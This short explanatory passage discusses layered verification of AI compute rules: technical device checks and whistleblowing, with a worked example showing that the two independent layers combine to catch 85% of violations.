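The layers fail for different reasons. A government or company can get around the technical checks by finding a flaw in a device, and Baker and colleagues expect these checks to remain vulnerable until research advances substantially. Whistleblowing depends on someone coming forward, but it can still work when a developer spreads its computing over many small sites that the technical checks would miss.

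Suppose technical checks would catch 70% of violations and whistleblowers would independently expose half. Together they would catch 85%. If officials acted on a whistleblower's report only when a technical check confirmed it, the total could not exceed 70%, because officials would not act on reports of violations the checks missed.
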